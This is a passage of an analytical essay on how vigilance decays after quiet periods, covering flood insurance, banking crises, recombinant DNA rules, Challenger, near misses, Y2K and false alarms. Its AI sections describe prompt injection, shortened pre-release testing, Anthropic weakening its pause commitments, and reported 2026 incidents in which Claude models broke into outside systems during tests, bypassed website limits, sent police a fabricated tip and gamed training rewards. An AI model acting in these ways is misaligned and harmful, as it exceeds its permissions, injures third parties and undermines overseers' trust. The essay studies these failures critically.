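Covid-19 then killed millions of people, and spending has since fallen again. Investment in research on vaccines, treatments and tests for pandemics was still declining in 2024, according to the Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *Report 2026* finds that outbreaks are becoming more frequent and more damaging, while the world is less able to recover from them. However, in February 2026 the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects,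 according to Fletcher's *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (2026). In September political leaders at the United Nations renewed their commitment to preparedness, according to WHO's *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics* (2026).

Research funding shrank while the board judged the danger to be growing, which suggests that vigilance decayed. The fall in spending from its Covid-19 peak doesn't establish decay, because nobody would expect governments to keep spending that much.

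### What voters reward

Politicians seeking re-election may have little reason to prevent disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Where the government raised relief spending from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote. Each additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and emergency planning, won no detectable votes.

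Preparedness was nevertheless a better bargain than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, or $6.7 million, reduced damage over the next four years by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. A dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in one presidential term. Including savings in later terms, after allowing for interest and wear on flood defences, brought the total to about $15. The first-term estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13, but even the lowest figure is more than the dollar spent. The average also overstates the return on the next project, because governments presumably start with the most urgent ones. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

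Voters rewarded relief payments made directly to individuals, but hardly responded to money for clearing debris or repairing public buildings. Perhaps they simply like receiving money. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not properly test whether paying people to strengthen their own houses would win votes.

These results describe a steady bias against prevention, which would exist even if nobody ever forgot a disaster. The history of the New Orleans levees looks more like a decay in vigilance. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, the federal government began improvements and planned to finish them by 1978. It postponed the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still incomplete when Katrina struck in 2005. Healy and Malhotra also cite two polls of city residents. In late 2006, 30% ranked repairing the levees and pumps among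 their top two rebuilding priorities, and by mid-2008 only 2% called hurricane protection their top concern. The polls asked different questions, so concern probably fell by less than those figures suggest.

Other researchers have a more favourable view of voters. Bechtel and Mannino found that people oppose spending on preparedness because they lack information about its advantages, not experience of disasters, according to WashU (2021). The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who concluded that legislators underestimate public support for preparation. People can support preparation and still not vote for the politicians who provide it, particularly if they never hear about the flood that a new levee stopped. But if legislators have misread the public, they are neglecting prevention because they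 wrongly fear that voters would punish them for spending on it.

### When calm creates the danger

A long calm can make banks more fragile, because lenders who have seen few losses may lend more and to riskier borrowers. The economist Hyman Minsky summed this up by saying that stability is destabilising. Flooding is different, because a river is no more likely to rise when the people beside it cancel their insurance.

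Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested the idea on 60 countries and 259 banking crises, with records going back as far as 1800. They measured calm by stock market volatility, meaning how widely monthly returns varied over a year. They then compared volatility with its long-run trend in the same country. They calculated the trend only from earlier years, because a forecaster at the time could not have known how volatile later decades would be.

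With inflation, public debt and other influences accounted for, long spells of unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. If volatility had averaged 1% further below its trend over the previous five years, the estimated probability of a crisis starting rose by about 1%. The effect was 0.64% when measured over one year and 0.84% over ten. The decline after five years makes sense if people eventually regard the calm as normal and stop adding to their risks.

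Danielsson and colleagues also had data from recent decades on what happened between the calm and the crisis. In 37 countries with data from the 1960s onwards, lending became excessive after long calm spells. In 31 countries with data from the 1980s, financial institutions also held more assets for each dollar of their own capital, which left them less able to absorb losses.

The study does not measure how attentive bank supervisors were, and something else, such as low interest rates, may have caused both the calm and the lending. But if Minsky was right, five years of unusually calm markets is slight evidence that a crisis is coming, whereas forty years without a flood is slight evidence that a village is safe.

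### How biologists earned the right to relax

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain kinds of work. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that would be strict at first and change as knowledge of the risks improved.

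In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued rules for recombinant DNA research. The rules prohibited some experiments and assigned the others to four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one with filtered air. Riskier work also required bacteria that scientists had weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory. Nobody had fallen ill from the research, but the rules were strict because nobody knew how likely that was.

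Scientists then investigated each step by which an accident could become an epidemic. Volunteers swallowed K-12, the strain of E. coli that most laboratories used, and it usually disappeared from their guts within days. In 1977, infectious disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. That same year, biologists discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium that acquired such a gene usually could not use it.

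In the most direct test, NIH scientists working in a maximum-security laboratory put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 bacteria. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. They reported in 1979 that these mice did not become infected, though some forms of the purified DNA could still cause infection when injected.

The NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA research in stages from January 1979, and by the early 1980s most work with the K-12 strain of E. coli needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. By then many laboratories had worked with recombinant DNA for years without a known case of illness from it. The NIH kept stricter controls on work with dangerous germs and genes for powerful toxins.

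The historian Susan Wright has argued that politics and money explain much of the loosening of the rules. Biologists were lobbying against a federal law, entrepreneurs were founding companies to exploit the technique, and American universities feared falling behind foreign ones. Participants at the Falmouth meeting concentrated on epidemics and said less about the danger to laboratory workers. The timing gives her argument some support, since the NIH proposed its first relaxation before the polyoma results were in. But the scientists had run experiments that could have undermined their case. Looser rules would have been much harder to defend if the mice had fallen ill, even under commercial pressure.

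### A test for relaxing

The biologists of 1980 and the homeowner who cancels his insurance nine years after a flood had both gone years without a disaster. But the biologists could explain which step in the feared chain of events would fail, while the homeowner has learned nothing about the river since he bought the policy. This suggests judging any proposal to reduce vigilance by whether anyone has learned how the danger works, not by how much time has passed.

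One way to apply the test is to ask for reasons to relax a precaution that don't mention the time since the last disaster. An official who wanted to relax the recombinant DNA rules could still have cited the evidence on K-12, interrupted genes and mice. One who wanted to cut pandemic grants in 2019 could have said that the laboratories were already equipped, which would have justified part of the cut. A member of Congress who postponed the New Orleans levees could have given very few reasons related to hurricanes.

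People can also believe they have learned when they have not. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many bankers thought new mathematical models let them measure and spread the risk of mortgages. They had fitted many of those models to data from years when American house prices rose almost everywhere. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers similarly treated safe shuttle flights as reassurance about a faulty seal. Learning is most reliable when it comes from a test that could have turned out badly, as the polyoma experiment could have.

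Long experience without visible harm can be evidence of safety if people repeat much the same activity and would notice the harm. Thousands of experiments with the E. coli strain K-12 were fairly similar, but researchers could have missed slow harms, because a cancer that took twenty years to develop would not have appeared by 1980.

The test also applies to institutions that never relax their precautions. If biologists had kept the 1976 rules after learning that most of the work was harmless, they would have delayed useful medicines and spent money on sealed rooms when they could have used it to protect people from something worse.

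### Where the comparison with AI fails

All the measurements of decay begin with a disaster. Gallagher could track the decline in insurance because a flood had first pushed purchases up, and pandemic budgets fell from peaks caused by anthrax, Ebola and Covid-19. Spending on AI safety grew for years without a catastrophe, so Gallagher's nine-year figure is no guide to how long an AI laboratory will stay careful. AI systems also become visibly more capable every few months, which may keep some people alert even when nothing goes wrong, whereas a river shows little sign of danger between floods.

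Engineers can use decades of records to estimate how often floods recur. A homeowner who has forgotten the last flood can look up the risk on a map, and a researcher can use the same map to judge whether the homeowner has become careless. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI, because the systems change every year. This makes it harder to prove that a laboratory's vigilance has decayed, since its managers can say they have revised their view of a danger nobody can measure.

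The changes also make the biologists' success harder to repeat. K-12 was the same feeble strain in 1980 as in 1975, so what scientists learned about it stayed true. AI developers replace their models within months. A laboratory could therefore justify a lasting relaxation of its precautions only by learning something that holds for many models, such as how training produces hidden aims.

The incentives also differ. In 2010 a homeowner who dropped flood insurance saved an average of about $593 a year, according to Michel-Kerjan and colleagues, and risked mainly his own house. An AI developer that cuts a month of testing can reach the market a month earlier, and other people would bear much of the damage from a serious accident. Banks are a closer match, since they profit from risk in calm times and may leave depositors or taxpayers with the losses. The early genetic engineers were ambitious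 too, but most of those in American universities depended on NIH grants, which they could lose if they broke the agency's rules. The leading AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, who want the next model soon.

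## Normalization of deviance and near misses

The engineers responsible for the space shuttle's boosters repeatedly found damage and investigated it each time, but the shuttle kept flying. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own safety standards because nothing bad has followed. A homeowner who drops his flood insurance, by contrast, has usually seen nothing go wrong.

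### The seals on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealing each joint. Under the original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all.

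| Flight | What engineers found | Why they accepted it | The new standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring | A ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed in tests, and they changed the putty protecting the joint | Slight erosion is tolerable |
| February 1984 | Erosion had returned | They calculated that it could not exceed 0.090 inches | Erosion is normal below a limit |
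| January 1985 | Soot had passed the first ring in two joints, after the coldest launch so far | The second ring was there as a backup, and such cold was rare | A brief leak past the first ring is tolerable |
| April 1985 | The first ring in one joint had failed, and gas had damaged the second | They blamed a badly fitted ring that a leak test had missed | NASA formally restricts launches, then waives the restriction for each flight |

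Each decision looked reasonable given the one before. In 1984 the engineers compared new damage with damage they had already studied rather than with the original standard, which allowed none. Their analysis also became more detailed with every incident, so the case for flying seemed to grow stronger as the seals performed worse. NASA claimed a safety factor of three because one ring had eroded only a third of the way to failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through has no safety factor, because the beam was never meant to crack.

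The pace of events made the change hard to see. Vaughan wrote in 2002 that the warnings were mixed, weak and routine. After the first seal damage, five flights returned with none. The cold of January 1985 seemed unlikely to recur. Every part of the shuttle came back with some unexpected wear, so worn seals did not stand out. She thought the same damage might have shocked NASA into reconsidering the design if it had all occurred on one flight or on several close together.

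On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F. NASA managers challenged them, partly because a ring had also leaked on a warm day, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The discussion focused on flights with damage, and almost nobody had looked at the flights without it, which contained much of the evidence. The commission later counted all 24 earlier flights and found damage on all four of the coldest but on only three of the other twenty. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300, though this figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the commission knew the results when it chose where to divide cold from warm.

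### Drift, disobedience, revision and error

People often use Vaughan's term for ordinary rule-breaking. Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* describes flagrant violations that become normal even though everyone involved knows better. His main example is a 2014 private jet crash in which the pilots had ignored their checklists. A commenter objected that Vaughan had argued nearly the opposite about NASA. In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers followed the procedures, which allowed them to classify a known fault as an acceptable risk. Their conduct looked deviant only to outsiders and, after the accident, to the engineers and managers themselves.

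Punishment and stricter inspection may stop people who knowingly break a rule, but they do little about people who believe they are following it.

Suppose a village has a rule that any seepage through the river bank must be repaired before winter. A warden who skips the inspection to go fishing is breaking a rule he accepts. An engineer drifts from the rule if she judges a small leak harmless and the next year excuses a larger one because it is only slightly worse. If she instead tests the clay, shows how much water it can safely let through and publishes a new limit, she has revised the standard for a reason. If the bank gives way because of an old pipe, the village has made an error but has not normalized a deviation, because nobody knew about the pipe and chose to tolerate it.

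Drift and revision can be hard to tell apart in practice. NASA's engineers also ran tests and set limits, but they set each limit after the damage had appeared, with a launch schedule to meet, and raised it when the seals did worse. In a real revision, people state what result would make them reverse the change, and they reverse it if that result occurs.

### When a near miss feels like a success

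A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. People can easily notice that the disaster was avoided and overlook that it could have happened.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and people from the space industry to judge a fictional manager who had skipped checks on a spacecraft under time pressure. In one version, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused a problem after launch, and only a lucky alignment with the sun saved the mission. In a third, the alignment was unlucky and the craft was lost. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. Participants rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the loss.

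Dillon and Tinsley also had people operate an imaginary Mars rover. A sandstorm was almost certain, and driving through it carried a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. About three quarters of those who had heard that the rover had survived earlier storms undamaged chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

Both groups said they believed the 40% chance of damage, so the first group had become more comfortable with the same danger rather than deciding it was smaller. That makes the result an example of decay rather than learning. Three escapes would have been a reason to doubt the figure, since a rover with a 40% chance of damage in each storm would survive three in a row only 22% of the time (0.6³). The stakes were imaginary, though, and a real engineer with a rover to lose might be more careful.

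In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that near misses can also make people more cautious. They gave people choices about hurricanes, holiday cruises and offshore oil drilling. People who read about an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen took more risk. People took more precautions when the description made it clear that disaster had almost happened, for instance by including damage close by. The same storm can therefore make a household more or less careful, depending on whether it remembers that the house was unharmed or that a tree nearly hit it.

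Serious errors are harder to mistake for successes, but their lessons fade too. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler (2015) found that drug companies paid more attention to safety after a serious error and made fewer such errors. Over time, partly because of this success, the companies' attention moved back to other goals, such as developing new products, and the risk of another error rose. Similarly, NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, but came to treat foam falling from the shuttle's fuel tank as a maintenance problem, although its own requirements prohibited such debris from hitting the orbiter. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged Columbia.

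### Trusting what models produce

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in his December 2025 essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He was particularly concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and an AI model that reads the text carries them out. Developers have no reliable defence against it. In Rehberger's account, companies nevertheless let models act on text from strangers, and gradually drop human checks because nothing bad has happened. He thinks they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

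Willison (2025), a programmer who had worried about the same thing for some time, asked in a comment on the essay whether anyone would care before prompt injection caused enough economic harm to make headlines.

Rehberger is right that a clean record can mean little. If one injection attempt in a thousand succeeds, a company that has faced a hundred attempts still has a 90% chance of a perfect record. An attacker can also keep changing the wording until something works, so the success rate would not stay at one in a thousand.

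His comparison with Challenger fits in that researchers have repeatedly shown companies successful attacks on their own products, much as NASA found damaged seals on boosters it recovered. It fits less well for a company that never required a person to approve its model's actions, because NASA had a written requirement to drift away from and such a company did not. Dropping a check can also be reasonable if the company has attacked its own product, measured how often it fails and limited what a successful attacker could do.

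Drift therefore plausibly describes companies that once required approval and stopped after a quiet spell. Rehberger's general argument doesn't show how many companies have done this. To find out, an outsider would need dated versions of their approval rules and the reasons staff gave for each change.

### Shorter tests before release

OpenAI's safety testing time fell from months for GPT-4 to days for some models in 2025, which looks like a similar gradual loosening of standards. If a model released after three weeks of testing causes no visible harm, two weeks seems acceptable for the next, and then one, so testing can shrink to a week without anyone deciding that a week is enough.

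At least two other explanations are possible. Testers may have automated work that people used to do by hand, in which case a week in 2026 could include more tests than a month did in 2023. Or managers may have known that the tests were too short and released the models anyway because a competitor was about to launch. Vaughan's concept would not apply to such a deliberate gamble.

The published testing periods don't show which of these explanations is correct. One way to find out would be to keep testing each model for several months after its release and count the dangerous abilities that testers missed in the first week of testing. If the number stayed near zero, the shorter tests would be a reasonable revision. Companies would also have to disclose which tests they had dropped.

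### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified measure if a specified sign of danger appears. For example, if a model became able to help make biological weapons, the company would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. If it could not put them in place in time, it would pause. On 24 February 2026 the company adopted a third version of the policy, which contains no such commitment to pause.

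Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. The company turned the more demanding future measures, including security strong enough to stop hackers working for governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a report on the risks from its models every three to six months.

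Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. Longer studies finished only after stronger models had come out. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, one company could not meet the highest standards alone, and Anthropic cited a judgement by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable states was not currently possible. Semafor reported that an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

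Another argument for the change is that the old rule gave Anthropic a motive to misjudge its own models, because finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have stopped the company's work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, makes this argument, and Williams and Freund take it seriously. NASA was in a similar position, since a finding that the seals were unsafe would have grounded the shuttle. A company that can admit to a risk without having to stop may describe the risk more honestly. Anthropic did raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment six months after the change, which is consistent with the argument but does not prove it.

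Critics mostly objected that people had relied on the promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with admitting that it would not keep its commitments, but thinks the reversal makes future promises by any laboratory harder to believe. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who is prominent among people who worry about AI and recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it, but still wanted Anthropic held to account for making the promise. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had once scolded a doubter for missing how clear the conditions for a pause were. He later said he had meant only that the policy set clear conditions, not that they would never change. Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had never believed in the policy.

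The history of the exceptions looks more like drift than the final decision does. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, issued in October 2024, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In the third, Anthropic starts from the lower level of protection and adds the stronger measures only if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. In two and a half years, an exception for emergencies had become the normal case. The company lists three further versions by 26 May 2026, with marked-up copies of the changes. Drift is easier to see when each version is compared with the one from 2023, since each change can look small compared with the previous version.

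The February decision was a reasoned revision. Anthropic announced it before any model had made it necessary, explained its reasons and said what it was giving up. The company did not argue that two quiet years had made the commitment unnecessary, so this was not vigilance decay in the strict sense. But it was not justified relaxation either, because what Anthropic had learned was about its tests, its rivals and its government, and nobody had shown that the danger was smaller.

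Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change that was also convenient. To judge this, outsiders would need to know whether the company expected one of its next models to trigger a pause under the old rules, and whether anyone inside had proposed keeping stricter commitments that were within its power. Williams and Freund suggest some, such as minimum spending on the safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old policy. Anthropic did delay a training run in late 2026 though it wasn't required to, but one voluntary delay can't show what the company would do if a competitor were ahead.

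### Claude models on real systems

Anthropic's 2026 incident disclosures provide more detail than the other cases because the company published several accounts and corrected itself between them. The most serious events were the four break-ins at outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, in which models had got around website restrictions or submitted forms they should not have, sometimes on sites run by American government agencies. Fortune reported that in one case a model performing example tasks on randomly selected pages sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing.

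| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest known break-in | January 2026 | August 2026 | about seven months |
| Earliest of the three break-ins disclosed in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | about three months |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |

Nobody was watching closely enough to notice these incidents sooner. Anthropic began the review that uncovered the first three break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and then found all three within about a day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the fake murder tip, according to The Straits Times'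 *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). If the discovery date in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) is right, Anthropic had known about the tip for at most eleven days before reporting it. The police had also missed the tip, because the notification had gone to spam.

The open internet connection behind the four break-ins was an error that neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about, so they could not have grown used to it.

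The weak monitoring is harder to classify. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It usually checked only a sample of transcripts from high-risk tests, after the tests had finished. A large security effort that spring had missed these tests, especially those run by outside partners. The gap seems to have been more an oversight than drift, since there is no sign that Anthropic once had a stricter standard for monitoring them. A run of apparently uneventful tests may still have made it easier to overlook.

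The strongest signs of normalization are in how Anthropic treated earlier warnings. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct alarms about faulty training environments as false, so the company trained models in them for longer than it should have. Anthropic suspects, but has not established, that such faults contributed to the break-ins. It had also seen milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models. Its September assessment found that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic had described both problems in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, and had released the models. This is close to the O-ring case, in which NASA found an anomaly, explained it and flew again.

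However, Anthropic's responses to two problems in 2026 suggest that it had not completely normalized faults in training. In February it noticed signs that a model was earning rewards without doing the work, and discarded three days of training to remove the behavior. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than a tenth of them as faulty, and returned those to use only after repairing them.

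Anthropic later reinterpreted the break-ins as Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin would recommend, treating a near miss that had looked like a partial success as a near failure. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims. It took some comfort from its newest model, which had stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. In September the company reran that test from various points and found that the model usually carried on, so the original stop may have been luck. Anthropic also withdrew its claim that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what they had written.

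Anthropic paused some tests and training, then resumed most of them with a monitor that can block dangerous actions as they happen. It asked outside partners to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, and to tell models what they must not do, rather than only that they have no internet access. It also began tightening the criteria for dismissing an alarm. After the milder cases came to light in October, it cut live web access for all internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

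Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has not published the discussions in which staff decided that the milder behaviour was acceptable for release, or said how many dismissed alarms turned out to be correct. Those records would show whether staff compared each new model with a fixed standard or only with the previous model. In September the company agreed to let METR investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts, and to let employees share confidential information.

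## False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the danger it named. The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond less strongly to a warning because earlier warnings were false alarms. The name comes from Aesop's fable in which a shepherd boy falsely shouts that a wolf is attacking, and nobody helps him when a real wolf comes. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct alarm as false, and people may make that mistake more easily when most earlier alarms were false.

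### Four kinds of unfulfilled warning

Most false alarms don't come from liars. The boy in the fable did lie, and once the villagers caught him, they had good reason to ignore his next warning.

Some false alarms come from honest errors. On 26 October 2024 Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people, as Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner recount in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*. It was the system's first public alert. People could reasonably trust the system less until its engineers had corrected the fault.

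A sound warning can also go unfulfilled because the danger, though real, was unlikely. In 1976 the authorities evacuated the area around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière, and no major eruption followed. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, later assessments judged the evacuation justified, while failures to warn people at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism.

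In an averted disaster, people prevent the harm by acting on the warning. If three villagers drive the wolf away before dawn, the ones who stayed in bed may conclude that the boy made it up, when they ought to trust him more than before. The flock looks the same in the morning whether or not a wolf came, so they would have to ask what the boy saw and what the three villagers did.

### The year 2000 bug

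Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s programmers warned that this "Y2K" bug could corrupt bank and payroll records. Others feared that it would shut down power stations and transport, which relied on small computers built into equipment. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong.

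Officials mostly saw the outcome of Y2K as a success, including those at two bodies with an interest in that conclusion. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted". The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which had helped coordinate the work, called it a uniquely successful experience in international cooperation.

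A US House subcommittee concluded that federal agencies had not wasted the more than $8 billion they spent on Y2K, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000). Its chairman pointed out that private companies had also spent heavily, and said their boards would not have permitted unnecessary work. But a board may pay for unnecessary work if it fears being sued. Stuart Umpleby's *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* acknowledges that the command centres on New Year's Eve 1999 could be explained partly as a defence against lawsuits, although the people staffing them were not certain that nothing would happen.

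The failures that did occur are better evidence that the Y2K bug was real. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) reported in March that many business systems had already mishandled dates, and said repairs had kept these failures isolated and undramatic. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages for months before anyone noticed, giving more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

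The main evidence against the repairs is that countries and organisations that had largely ignored the problem experienced little more difficulty than those that had worked hard on it, as the CFO admitted, though it thought the work worthwhile. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded that most of the spending had been unproductive or at least misdirected. For most systems, the sceptics' alternative was to "fix on failure", treating the bug like any other and repairing what broke. Events in 1999 suggested that this would be enough. Many programs deal with future dates, and the consultancy Gartner had expected about 30% of failures to come before 2000. In *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls that 1999 passed without a serious incident, which led a minority to predict that the new year would be uneventful even for the unprepared.

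Defenders of the repairs can explain part of the comparison. Poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. People who had done nothing could also benefit from others' repairs, because a supplier that had corrected a program for its American customers could sell the corrected version everywhere. These explanations are plausible, but they don't show that so much repair was needed in advance.

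The public heard at least two warnings about Y2K. The warning about business records was sound, and the repairs probably averted a great many failures. Umpleby reports that fewer embedded systems were vulnerable than people had feared, so the warning about those was largely an honest error. People still dispute how much of the work could have waited. Settling that would require comparing similar firms that used the same software, some of which repaired it beforehand and some only after it failed.

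### When a warning is worth giving

A standard rule for responding to uncertain warnings is to act when the probability of the danger, p, is greater than C/L, where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would avoid. Acting costs C whether or not the danger comes, while doing nothing costs pL on average, so acting is worthwhile when pL is greater than C. If sandbags cost £2,000 and would prevent £100,000 of damage, a village should lay them whenever the chance of a flood is above 2%.

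Katja Grace applies the same reasoning to the fable on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth accepting for one rescue. One reader objected that the shepherd's neighbours also have to get out of bed, and they have less to lose because the sheep aren't theirs. For example, if there is a 5% chance of a wolf, and a wolf would be 100 times as bad as an alarm for the shepherd but only 10 times as bad for each neighbour, responding is worthwhile for the shepherd but not for the neighbours.

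| | Cost of responding | Loss avoided | Threshold for acting | Average loss from ignoring a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd | 1 | 100 | 1% | 5 |
| Neighbour | 1 | 10 | 10% | 0.5 |

The shepherd should shout even though his neighbours should stay at home, and they can all agree about the danger from the wolf. The neighbours' absence doesn't mean they have stopped believing him. Staying at home would have been right even the first time he shouted, so this isn't a cry-wolf effect.

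A forecaster is well calibrated if the events he calls 5% likely happen 5% of the time. If a perfectly calibrated shepherd gives a warning each time he thinks a wolf is 5% likely to come, 19 in 20 of his warnings will be false alarms. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that twenty warnings in a row will all be false alarms.

Seismologists have a formula for what such a record is worth to the people who hear the warnings. *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning* describes a measure by Minson and colleagues that gives the share of losses a warning system saves:

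(1 − (f + 1)/r) / (m + 1)

Here f is the number of false alarms per correct alarm, m is the number of missed events per correct alarm, and r is the loss divided by the cost of responding. With nineteen false alarms per correct one and no misses, the shepherd, whose r is 100, saves 1 − 20/100, or 80% of his losses. A neighbour whose r is 10 and who responds to every alarm gets 1 − 20/10, or −100%, because responding costs him twice what he would have lost to the wolf.

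The shepherd could pay the neighbours to come. At a 5% risk, he gains 4 on average from a successful defence, after his own costs, while each neighbour loses 0.5 by coming, so he could compensate up to eight of them.

Similarly, a researcher who fears human extinction from AI and a minister who would have to answer for delays to the industry might both put the risk at 5% and still disagree about what to do. The rule can't settle their disagreement alone, because it justifies acting on almost any probability if one side counts the loss as nearly infinite. They then have to argue about how anyone arrived at the 5% and whether the proposed measure would avert the disaster.

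The simple rule also leaves out the damage a false alarm does to later warnings. Call that damage k, which is larger the sooner people stop listening. A warning is false with probability 1 − p, so it is worth giving when pL exceeds C + (1 − p)k, which means p must exceed (C + k)/(L + k). If k were 5 for the shepherd, his threshold would rise from 1% to 5.7%, and he should keep quiet about a 5% risk.

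### Whether people stop listening

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984) by threatening volunteers with electric shocks. In one design, they heard three warnings over three minutes and could protect themselves at any point before the shock was due. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as they heard the first warning. Breznitz measured fear and behaviour, and reported a strong and reliable false alarm effect, in which people reacted less to a threat after an earlier one had been cancelled.

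In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), 138 students worked on other tasks while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly three quarters when three quarters were true. This is a poor strategy if all the alarms look alike and a miss is as bad as a needless response. Someone who answers 75% of such alarms at random is right 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), but would be right 75% of the time by answering every one. About a tenth of the students answered all the alarms or none, as the cost-loss rule recommends.

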